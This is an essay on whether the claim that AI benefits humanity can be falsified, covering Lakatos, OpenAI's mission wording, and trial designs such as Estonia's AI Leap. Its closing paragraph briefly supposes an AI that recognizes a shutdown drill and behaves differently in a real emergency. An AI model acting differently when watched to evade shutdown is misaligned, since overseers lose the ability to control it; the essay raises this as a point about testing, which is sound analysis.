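Anyone who wants to keep H can give up part of A instead. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. Quine held that we could keep any belief "come what may" if we changed enough of our other beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

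Giving up part of A is often the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. But when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, the same reasoning led them to propose a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

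In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish useful repairs to a theory from empty ones. He saw nothing wrong with scientists protecting the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he called a series of such adjustments *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise, he called it *degenerating*.

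Lakatos gave Marxism as his example of a degenerating theory. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society. When living standards rose and the revolution happened in Russia, they offered explanations that Lakatos called "cooked up after the event". But he also thought that people should be patient with a young theory because it may need decades to succeed, so his test doesn't specify when its supporters must abandon it.

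### Four things to change after bad news

"AI benefits humanity" cannot be tested until someone specifies an outcome, a time horizon, a counterfactual and a rule for combining effects on different people. With all four, it could become the claim that the world's average life rating in 2035 will be at least 0.1 steps higher than it would have been without AI. If the best estimate in 2035 is that AI has lowered the average, a defender can still keep the general claim by changing any of the four. Under Lakatos's test, the change is worth taking seriously if it leads to a new prediction that comes true.

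| What changes | Explanation after the bad news | New prediction that would give it substance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI raised people's expectations, so they rate better lives lower | People who receive AI in trials become healthier even if their ratings fall |
| Time horizon | Firms need longer to reorganize | Early adopters overtake similar firms by a stated year |
| Counterfactual | Ratings would have fallen even further without AI | Ratings fall further in comparable places with less AI |
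| Rule for adding up | A few people lost a lot, but most gained | More than half of people are better off than they would have been |

A defender who offers only the explanation saves the claim without learning anything about AI. If the defender also makes one of these predictions and it turns out to be right, that supports the explanation, just as the discovery of Neptune supported the idea that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit.

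The freedom to choose adds up quickly. With five possible outcomes, four horizons, three counterfactuals and four rules for adding up, there are

5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240

versions of the claim. Evidence could count against each of them. But someone who never specifies which version they mean can go on believing that AI benefits humanity as long as one of the 240 survives, and can add a later horizon whenever an old one passes.

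Großmann similarly argues that claims about alignment are difficult to falsify when judged by eventual effects, because the time horizon is unclear. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have had good reason to call it aligned. If transformers contributed to severe harm decades later, someone could look back and call the same system misaligned. Großmann would therefore fix the target in advance, as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Humanity-level alignment requires hindsight because it is a standard about outcomes, but the people who apply it can still decide beforehand which outcome to judge and when.

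### Which readings evidence can refute

Some readings of the claim are much easier to refute than others.

| Reading | What would refute it | Can anyone settle it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | One uncompensated loser | Yes, and it is almost certainly false |
| Most people gain | Half of humanity or more no better off | Not without an agreed counterfactual |
| The total rises | A total no higher than it would have been | Not without an agreed counterfactual and rule for adding up |
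| AI will benefit humanity in the end | Only an irreversible disaster | No, because it has no date |
| AI could benefit humanity | Proof that it is impossible | Hardly, since almost any outcome fits |
| We will ensure that AI benefits humanity | Nothing, because it is a promise | People can judge whether the company kept it, if it was clear enough |

The claim that everyone gains is false if even one person ends up worse off, such as a translator who loses her job and never recovers. Nobody can compensate the dead, and The Conversation reports that OpenAI faces wrongful-death lawsuits, though these are only allegations.

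To see why "in the end" is so hard to refute, let B(t) be the benefit of AI in year t. The claim is then

there is a year T such that B(t) > 0 in every year after T

No finite number of years can prove the claim, because B could turn negative even after fifty positive years. Bad years alone can't disprove it either, since T could be year 51 if B is negative for the first fifty. Human extinction would disprove it, but nobody would be left to observe the result. If the claim included a date, a single year could disprove it. For example, "B will be positive in 2040" is false if B is zero or less in 2040.

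If OpenAI's mission is a promise of effort, evidence can't show it to be false, because a promise can only be kept or broken. A bad outcome for humanity wouldn't even prove that OpenAI broke the promise, just as a house collapsing in an earthquake doesn't prove that its builder broke a promise to do his best.

### OpenAI's changing words

OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission several times, and critics could suspect it of trying to keep its claim from being refuted. In its tax forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, it described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The scholar of nonprofit accountability who reported the change in The Conversation takes it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of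 safety.

Under the old mission, OpenAI could have benefited humanity and still failed, either because its AI was unsafe or because it let investors' returns dictate its decisions. The new wording drops both conditions, which makes it easier to satisfy. But it also replaces "humanity" with "all of humanity", which is more demanding, at least if OpenAI means it literally.

The timing also counts against the idea that OpenAI invented the new sentence to escape criticism. In a February 2023 post about planning for AGI, OpenAI already gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, while its tax forms still contained the word "safely". The later form matched this public wording.

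A more serious loss is the limit on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025. The limit, described in the same post, was meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Anyone could have checked whether an investor had received more than the limit, whereas people can keep disagreeing about whether a product "safely benefits humanity".

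The plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026 has three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone. The only future date they give is March 2028, by which time AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. They give no date or figure for the shared gains. In a footnote, they add that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws and driving licences. That is a fair account of cars, but it also explains in advance any bad outcome from AI, since people could always blame society for preparing too little.

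NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reported the title of OpenAI's plan as "Built to benefit everyone", but the title on OpenAI's website is "Built for broad benefit". One person left worse off would refute a claim of benefit to everyone, but not a claim of broad benefit. If OpenAI changed the title after publication, it moved to a claim that is easier to defend, though also more realistic.

In its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI gives human empowerment as its core aim and doesn't use the word "benefit". Empowerment and benefit are different, since people can become able to do more and still be worse off, like a gambler who gets a faster betting app. But the statement isn't necessarily a retreat, because empowerment was already one of the company's principles in April and OpenAI has not withdrawn its mission. The statement also includes a stricter commitment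 than the mission does, which is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. If OpenAI built such a system anyway, it would clearly have broken its word.

In April, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. The November statement mentions that the company paused training in September to work on safety, but it doesn't explain how maximizing empowerment relates to benefiting all of humanity. That falls short of the transparency Altman promised.

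OpenAI had never predicted a measurable benefit by a particular date, so none of these changes was a response to a failed prediction. They are better understood as ordinary revisions by a company whose structure and worries had changed. But because none of them added a date or a quantity, the claim remained as hard to test as before.

### Whether any result would be decisive

People who think the claim is unfalsifiable in practice have a strong argument. A defender can honestly answer bad news with reasonable explanations: new technologies often take years to pay off, people's expectations affect how they rate their lives, and nobody can observe the world without AI. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers at least agreed on where it was. AI's supporters and critics have no comparable agreement on whether humanity is better off, because observation can't show whether gains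 for ten people outweigh losses for ninety. And as AI spreads, fewer people remain unaffected by it for researchers to compare with everyone else.

In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objects that arguments of this kind treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable. It may be reasonable to blame one disappointing productivity report on the J-curve. If defenders had blamed twenty reports on it and productivity still hadn't risen, the explanation would remain logically possible but would no longer be reasonable.

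Scientists overcame this problem when they studied smoking. Nobody ran a trial that made a random half of its participants smoke for decades, yet by the mid-1960s most experts accepted that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar patients who didn't. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that those who smoked more were more likely to die of lung cancer. People who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued.

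The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out what this would require. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers and a gene is the whole reason, then

share of smokers with the gene ≥ 9 × share of non-smokers with the gene

If 10 per cent of non-smokers had the gene, at least 90 per cent of smokers would need to have it. If 12 per cent of non-smokers had it, 108 per cent of smokers would need it, which is impossible. Nobody found such a gene, and a gene couldn't easily explain why giving up smoking lowered the risk. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence for decades, but scientists didn't need their agreement to reach a conclusion.

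The research on smoking shows that a broad causal claim can be settled without a decisive experiment and without persuading everyone who has money at stake. But smoking was an easier case than AI. Its effect on lung cancer was enormous, everyone agreed that lung cancer was bad, and other people's smoke had a small enough effect that non-smokers could serve as a comparison. The studies also established only that smoking kills. Showing that tobacco has left humanity worse off would require weighing the deaths against smokers' pleasure and tobacco farmers' incomes. Few people find that comparison difficult, because there are so many deaths. The estimate of lives saved by vaccines is convincing for a similar reason. Converging evidence could therefore settle whether AI has reduced deaths from breast cancer, but it could settle whether AI benefits humanity only if AI's effects were very large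 and mostly in one direction.

Extreme outcomes would refute the claim on any plausible standard, such as AI causing an epidemic that killed half of humanity, or leaving nearly everyone poorer, sicker and less free. The claim therefore has some content. But Popper held that the more a theory forbids, the better it is, and a claim that only a disaster could refute forbids very little.

Evidence can also show parts of the claim to be false, and it has already done so for some. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who had practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in a later exam, so access to the chatbot did not help pupils in those schools learn. AI may still help in other subjects or in medicine, and nobody has specified how many such failures would refute the larger claim. If a company had listed the ten most important benefits it expected from AI and agreed to give up the claim if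 seven failed to appear, each failure would bring the claim closer to refutation.

The claim that AI benefits humanity, as AI companies now state it, cannot be falsified in practice. This is partly because data are missing, but also because the companies have not committed to an outcome, a date, a comparison and a rule for adding up benefits and harms. Doing so would make the claim much easier to test, even without new data.

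### The claim that AI harms humanity

The claim that AI harms humanity needs the same four things. If its supporters also leave them unspecified, both sides can find a version of their claim that fits the same facts. For example, if ten people gain $1,000 each and ninety lose $50 each, an optimist can point to the rise in total income and a pessimist to the ninety people who lost money.

The claim that "AI will destroy us in the end" also has no date by which it would be proved false. Every year that people survive is compatible with it, and its supporters can say that the systems are not yet capable enough or that precautions worked. Precautions may well have worked, but nobody can observe a disaster that a company prevented by delaying a model. As with the optimists' revisions to their claim, the explanation is easier to test if it leads to a new prediction, for example that developers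 with weaker precautions will have more serious accidents.

OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it didn't know how this would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry". People could find out that the fear was mistaken because it concerned one particular model, but a fear about language models in general would be much harder to disprove.

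In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticize both those who praise AI as humanity's saviour and those who treat extinction as the overriding concern. They object that estimates of AI's risks come from expert opinion rather than from repeated trials, such as coin flips. They also reject calculations that multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, so that the risk outweighs any harm to people alive now.

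A single survey answer about extinction is nearly impossible to check. Forecasters are easier to check if they give dated probabilities for many smaller events, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to a million people by 2030. If a forecaster gives fifty unrelated events a 20 per cent chance each, about ten should happen. If thirty happen, or none, the forecasts were poor.

A warning about AI's risks can be right even if the outcome is good, just as a drunk driver can be unfit to drive and still arrive safely. But critics who claim that AI is already making humanity worse off need the same evidence as companies that claim it makes humanity better off. Both claims compare people's lives with what they would have been without AI, so if researchers can't make that comparison, they can't test either claim.

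## Parts of the claim that could be tested

"AI benefits humanity" could mean many things. An AI company could make one of them testable by choosing an effect it expects AI to have on a particular group of people and stating in advance what result would prove it wrong.

In The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests numerical targets for AI, such as detecting early diabetic eye disease in retinal scans with more than 95 per cent accuracy, or helping to design three new antibiotic compounds within a year. An independent consortium would run the tests. These targets are much clearer than "all of humanity", but like other benchmarks, most of them measure what AI can do rather than how people fare. As the eye disease target is worded, a program could also meet it by calling every scan healthy, which would be 96 per cent accurate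 if 4 of every 100 people screened had the disease.

### A claim that can fail

Suppose a country has 150 upper secondary schools, and 10,000 of their students will take a national mathematics exam in May 2028. A developer wants to sell the government an AI tutor and says it helps students learn. The developer could commit to the following claim.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Population | All 10,000 students, whether or not they use the tutor |
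| Outcome | Their score in the national exam, which they take without AI |
| Comparison | 75 schools that get the tutor in September 2027 and 75 that get it a year later, with chance deciding which |
| Date | The exam in May 2028, with a verdict by the end of September |
| Success | Scores are at least 0.10 standard deviations higher with the tutor, the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, and the weakest third of students also gain on average |
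| Failure | The whole interval is below 0.10, or the weakest third clearly lose |
| Who decides | The national statistics office analyses the data, and a panel that neither the developer nor the education ministry appoints publishes the verdict |

A gain of 0.10 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of the ranking past about 4 of every 100 other students. In the trials that Contractor and Reyes combined, the average gain was 0.18, but in a whole country many students would ignore the tutor. If 60 per cent used it and gained 0.18 each, the national average would rise by 0.11.

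A trial of this size could plausibly estimate the effect to within about 0.06 if researchers account for students' earlier marks. An estimate below 0.04 would be a failure, even if the tutor had done no harm, because the developer promised a larger effect. An estimate between 0.04 and 0.10 would be inconclusive.

The developer can no longer defend the claim by changing the outcome, the date, the comparison or the rule for adding up. If scores don't rise, for example, it can't switch to measuring students' enjoyment of learning, which was 11 per cent higher with AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment.

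### Why the thresholds must come first

*Preregistration* means publicly registering a study's plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results. Suppose the estimate turns out to be 0.07. The developer and a critic may both be sincere when the developer calls 0.05 a worthwhile gain and the critic calls anything under 0.10 a waste of money. But once they know the result, nobody can tell which threshold either would have chosen without knowing it.

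The measured benefit of an AI tool can depend on which outcome is chosen. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of just answering them, with more than 300 college students. Those offered study mode scored roughly 15 per cent higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources. In neuroscience, the two groups' results were indistinguishable. OpenAI reported both results, but a company free to choose its exam afterwards could have reported only the one in microeconomics.

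When a trial is registered also matters. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a trial in May 2026 that had begun in June 2024. A plan registered late can still be useful if nobody has looked at the outcomes, but readers have to trust that nobody has.

### Offering AI to a random half

Researchers can't stop people from opening a free chatbot, but they can encourage a random half to start by giving them a subscription or a lesson. In such a *randomized encouragement* trial,

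effect on people whom the offer moved = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

Suppose the offer raises AI use from 30 to 50 per cent and the average life rating by 0.02 steps. The effect on the people who started using AI because of the offer is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1 steps.

This calculation assumes that the offer affects people only by getting them to use AI, and that it discourages nobody from using it. A lesson that also taught people to manage their time would break the first assumption. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) shows that the method identifies the effect only for people who respond to the offer. The effect may be quite different for people who would have used AI anyway and for those who would refuse it either way.

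Encouragement trials also need a lot of people. If the offer changes the behaviour of one person in five, the average effect is a fifth as large, so the trial needs 25 times as many participants. Detecting a benefit of 0.1 steps would then take about 157,000 people in each group instead of 6,300.

A trial needs fewer people when the AI advises officials, who are more likely to follow the advice. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested GeoMatch, a program that recommends which Swiss canton a refugee should live in. Placement officers saw the recommendation for a randomly chosen group of cases and could override it. The researchers had specified in advance three ways to measure whether refugees went to the recommended canton. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), a government randomly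 chose where a machine-learning system would guide supplies of medicines, and researchers measured how much medicine people consumed. Both trials tested effects on people outside a laboratory, but neither involved chatbots.

Malta is giving residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus if they complete a course on AI, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). The government could cheaply run an encouragement trial by sending personal invitations to a random half of the residents who haven't enrolled, then comparing the two halves a year later. Comparing people who enrolled with those who didn't would mostly compare keen people with reluctant ones, since people choose whether to enrol.

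### Making some places wait

People who don't yet have AI can serve as a comparison for those who do. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared users of a wellbeing chatbot with people on a waiting list. Users reported more resilience but no significant change in negative emotions. According to the paper, some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported rather than from the chatbot's advice.

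A trial that puts individuals on a waiting list for AI still misses spillovers. People on the list may also begin using AI early because they copy those who already have it. Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos (2026) registered a study, *AI Adoption Spillovers*, of whether students start using AI after sitting behind classmates who use it. If they do, a trial that gives AI to half a class will underestimate its effect, because the other half will gradually adopt it too.

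Both problems are smaller when whole regions wait for AI and the share of people who get it varies between regions, a design like that of the French job-search trial by Crepon and colleagues. Suppose a government gives AI to nobody in some towns and to half of adults in others, and nobody else uses it. Life ratings average 6.00 in the towns without AI. In the other towns, they average 6.06 among users and 5.96 among non-users. An ordinary trial would measure a gain of 0.10, the difference between users and non-users. But non-users have lost 0.04, which suggests that the loss would double to 0.08 if everyone had AI, so the gain from universal use would be only 0.02.

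Such a trial is expensive because many of the participants are needed to measure the spillover. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) proves that designs better at detecting spillovers are worse at detecting the average effect. Adding people in the same few towns helps little, because a factory closure would affect all of them at once. The delay is also politically difficult, though it is easiest to defend when a government can't supply every region immediately anyway.

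Chen and colleagues looked for spillovers on a smaller scale in their hospital trial by randomly choosing which doctors' patients could be offered the chatbot. Patients who were not offered it got the same treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients who were. That is reassuring, but only half of the chosen doctors' patients were offered the chatbot, and about 17 per cent of those used it. Roughly one in twelve of these doctors' patients therefore arrived with its advice, and doctors might change their habits if nearly all their patients did.

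### Estonia's national trial

Estonia has begun a project that resembles the worked example. The programme, AI Leap, launched in 2025 and covered all 154 upper secondary schools in its pilot year, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants. The education ministry and private partners each provide half of the €4 million budget. In late January 2026, students received access to an app, based on ChatGPT, that asks them questions before it helps. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* says the trial will last 12 months.

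The trial will use chat logs and standardized tests, and will track students' motivation and persistence. But every student could use the app from January, and 64 to 90 per cent already used commercial AI tools for schoolwork, so it will be hard to learn how students would have done without AI. The trial may be better at showing whether the Estonian app improves on an ordinary chatbot.

By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them, or about 19 per cent of all students, used the app each week. If only those weekly users gained, and each gained 0.18 standard deviations, the national average would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations. That is too small to pass the test in the worked example, although use may have grown since.

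OpenAI's involvement gives the researchers access to the logs but makes the trial less independent. OpenAI also wants each education system to define success for itself, which is sensible if each system does so before the results arrive. Apolitical expected the results later in 2026. Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, announced on 13 November that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year.

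National test scores couldn't replace the trial. Estonia's Ministry of Education and Research (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that the country's 15-year-olds averaged 508 points in mathematics, which is a useful baseline. But a later rise could have many causes, and most students in AI Leap are older than 15.

### Paying a town to stop

Researchers could also survey people about how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to lose access to AI, as Bursztyn and colleagues did for social media. The answers would reflect some spillovers that trials miss, as long as the survey includes non-users.

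People's answers are reliable only if they believe that everyone might really lose access. Based on the valuations in the Stanford survey, about 71 per cent of users would accept $100 to give up AI for a month, slightly more than the two thirds that Bursztyn and colleagues needed on each campus. In a town with 30,000 users, that would cost about $2.1 million, and researchers would still have to check that people had stopped using AI. The result would also omit any benefits that residents don't know about, such as a drug that AI will help discover in five years. A similar offer to a whole country would be hard to believe, so national surveys would have to rely on hypothetical answers.

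### Linking use to official records

Researchers can use registers of hospital visits, exam results and taxes to track people for years without surveying them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of people's jobs. They compared changes in earnings and hours among workers and workplaces with and without chatbots, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. A prediction in 2022 that chatbots would raise their users' pay by 5 per cent within two years would therefore have been wrong in Denmark. But the result covers only tools from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison cannot detect effects shared by all Danish workers.

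Researchers could replace the surveys with companies' own records. An AI company would tell a statistics office how many hours each consenting user spent on its AI each month, without sharing transcripts. The office would match these records to its registers and replace names with codes. Researchers would work on the office's computers and take away only tables about large groups. If the company also made offers to a random half of people, researchers could use the registers to follow, at little extra cost, the huge samples that encouragement trials need.

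The main weakness is consent, because people who discuss their debts with a chatbot may be the least willing to let anyone link that use to their tax records. Privacy rules, though reasonable, also make results harder to check, because a sceptic in another country can't simply download the data and repeat the analysis. According to Statistics Denmark's *Access to data*, only authorized research environments can use its records on individuals, and foreign institutions can't obtain that authorization, although foreign users can sometimes get access.

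### Reporting a range

Sometimes the data are compatible with a range of effects. *Partial identification* means reporting that whole range and the assumptions behind it.

Suppose the Chinese hospital wants to know what would happen to prescriptions if every patient used the chatbot. Chatbot use lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points among the 17 per cent who used it when they could. The trial gives no information about its effect on the other 83 per cent. If 87 per cent of them normally get a prescription, using the chatbot could at most lower that share by 87 points, to zero, or raise it by 13 points, to 100. The overall effect must therefore lie between

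0.17 × (−27) + 0.83 × (−87) ≈ −77 points

0.17 × (−27) + 0.83 × 13 ≈ +6 points

This is a very wide range, but it would still rule out a 10-point rise in prescriptions from universal use. The range narrows to −27 to −4.6 if we assume that the chatbot would not increase prescriptions among the other patients and would affect them no more than it affected its users. Neither range accounts for the possibility that doctors would change how they treat everyone.

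### How large the missing harms would have to be

A break-even calculation asks how bad the unmeasured effects would have to be to cancel a measured gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their total on 115.33 million users, or 56 per cent of adults aged 18 to 64, which implies about 206 million adults in that age group. With the July 2026 estimate of users' gains,

$183 billion ÷ 206 million ≈ $890 per adult per year

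AI's total effect is negative if its unmeasured harms exceed its unmeasured benefits by more than about $890 per adult per year, or about $17 a week. If this net harm fell on only one adult in a hundred, each of them would have to lose more than about $89,000 a year for the total to be negative.

The threshold depends on how the survey treats the highest valuations. Using the March 2026 results, it would be about $440 if valuations were capped at $200, and about $1,360 if they were capped at $1,000. A hidden loss can also be larger than the visible gain, as the students' valuations of TikTok showed.

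Like the Stanford survey, the calculation leaves out people over 64 and scientific discovery, among other things, and a total in dollars can't show whether most people benefit. Some harms that look small each year are very large in dollars. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in American policy, an extra risk of death of about 1 in 11,000 each year would cancel the whole $890, even without any risk of catastrophe.

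### Several indicators or one index

An evaluator could combine results on exams, health, pay and friendships into one index or report them separately. An index gives a clear answer, but it can hide opposite effects. If an AI tutor raises students' recall by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers their persistence by 0.2, an index that weights the two equally shows no change.

A panel of separate indicators shows the difference. OECD (2026) uses a "multi-dimensional dashboard" of student learning in its report on Estonia, though parts of it omit some countries because of missing data. But a panel lets a company advertise only the indicators that improved, including any that improved by chance.

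A panel of indicators with a decision rule set in advance is the better choice for AI. For example, success might require improvement in at least six of ten, and no clear decline in health or unaided learning. The rule still involves judgements about what matters, but people can see those judgements and object before the results arrive.

Developers shouldn't choose the indicators alone, because they may favour ones their products can easily improve. Aspen Digital instead began with a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, in which hunger, poverty and health were among the top priorities.

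### What bounded tests leave out

The most serious objection is that the easiest effects to test may be the least important. Exam scores and prescriptions could improve for ten years while a few companies gained lasting control over governments, or people lost the ability to shut down the systems they depended on. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, Erika's account of a workshop at MIT on AI and human flourishing, quotes the systems researcher Donella Meadows: "No one can define or measure justice, democracy, security, freedom, truth, or love."

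No number of successful school trials would make up for a permanent loss of political freedom, so a pass in one area should never count as evidence about another. Tests in single areas are still worth running. A government needs to know if AI tutors make students worse at mathematics, even if greater dangers exist.

Some claims about the larger dangers can also be tested. A claim that AI isn't concentrating power could fail if three companies controlled more than a stated share of the world's AI computing by 2030, or if hospitals couldn't operate for a week without one supplier. A claim that people remain in control could fail if staff couldn't shut down a system within ten minutes during an unannounced drill. A failed drill would be strong evidence that they had already lost some control, but a successful one would be weaker evidence that they still had it, because a system that recognized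 the drill might behave differently in a real emergency.
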